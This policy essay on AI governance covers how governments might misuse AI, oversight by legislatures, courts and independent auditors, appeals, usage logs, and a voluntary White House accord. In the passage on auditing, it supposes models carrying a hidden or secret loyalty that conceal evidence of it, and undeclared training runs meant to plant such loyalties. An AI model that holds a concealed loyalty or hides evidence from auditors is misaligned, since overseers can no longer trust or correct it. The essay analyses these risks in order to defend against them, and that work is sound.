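Having several developers protects better against a rogue company than against a rogue government. If one company's head plans a coup, the others can warn the authorities and offer them comparable models. But a government that wants help with something unlawful needs only one willing developer, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. If each developer has an 80% chance of refusing, a government that asks three of them finds a willing one about half the time, compared with 20% if it can ask only one. RUSI writes that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet and sought their own deals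 while Anthropic was in its dispute with the Defense Department. A sole developer would be a better obstacle only if it were independent of the government, which Hadshar and Davidson think unlikely.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent groups. Legislatures and courts are obvious candidates because they are supposed to restrain a government that breaks the law. A legislative committee with a frontier model could search the code of a military system for hidden commands. In the US, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could employ specialists to do this for Congress, so the 535 members wouldn't all need accounts. GAO already audits nuclear and pathogen programmes for them. It should check one developer's systems with another developer's model, since a model with a secret loyalty might hide the evidence.

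Courts would find it harder to oversee a secret AI programme, because they act when somebody brings a case, and a person who doesn't know about the programme can't bring one. The United States has had a special court for intelligence surveillance since 1978, but it usually hears only the government's side. A similar court for AI would need a lawyer whose job is to argue against the officials and who has access to the same model and secret documents as they do.

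Published criteria and appeals are the easiest improvements to make, and neither requires officials to reveal how they test a model. Under the select-agent rules, officials publish the grounds for refusing a person but keep the intelligence behind particular refusals private. By the time of the National Research Council's review, more than a third of the people who had appealed had won, so a system without appeals would probably exclude a fair number of people by mistake. Appeals about access to an AI model would have to be decided quickly. If an open-weight equivalent appears within four months, a ruling after six months is too late for a hospital that wanted to repair its software first.

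The White House framework reportedly includes detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. Logs deter misuse by people who expect someone else to read them, so they should go to an auditor whom neither the company nor the president can dismiss. Even an independent auditor may read them too late to prevent harm, so it would be safer to require the auditor's consent before the most dangerous uses, such as retraining a model that the military will rely on.

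An auditor who can see how a company uses its chips could also make a limit on speed more credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep racing if each finds out too late that the other has stopped, and an auditor could shorten that delay. The auditor might also notice an undeclared training run, whether it was meant to beat a rival or to give a model a hidden loyalty. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for outside auditors and independent board committees. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, contains no penalties, doesn't limit speed and doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.
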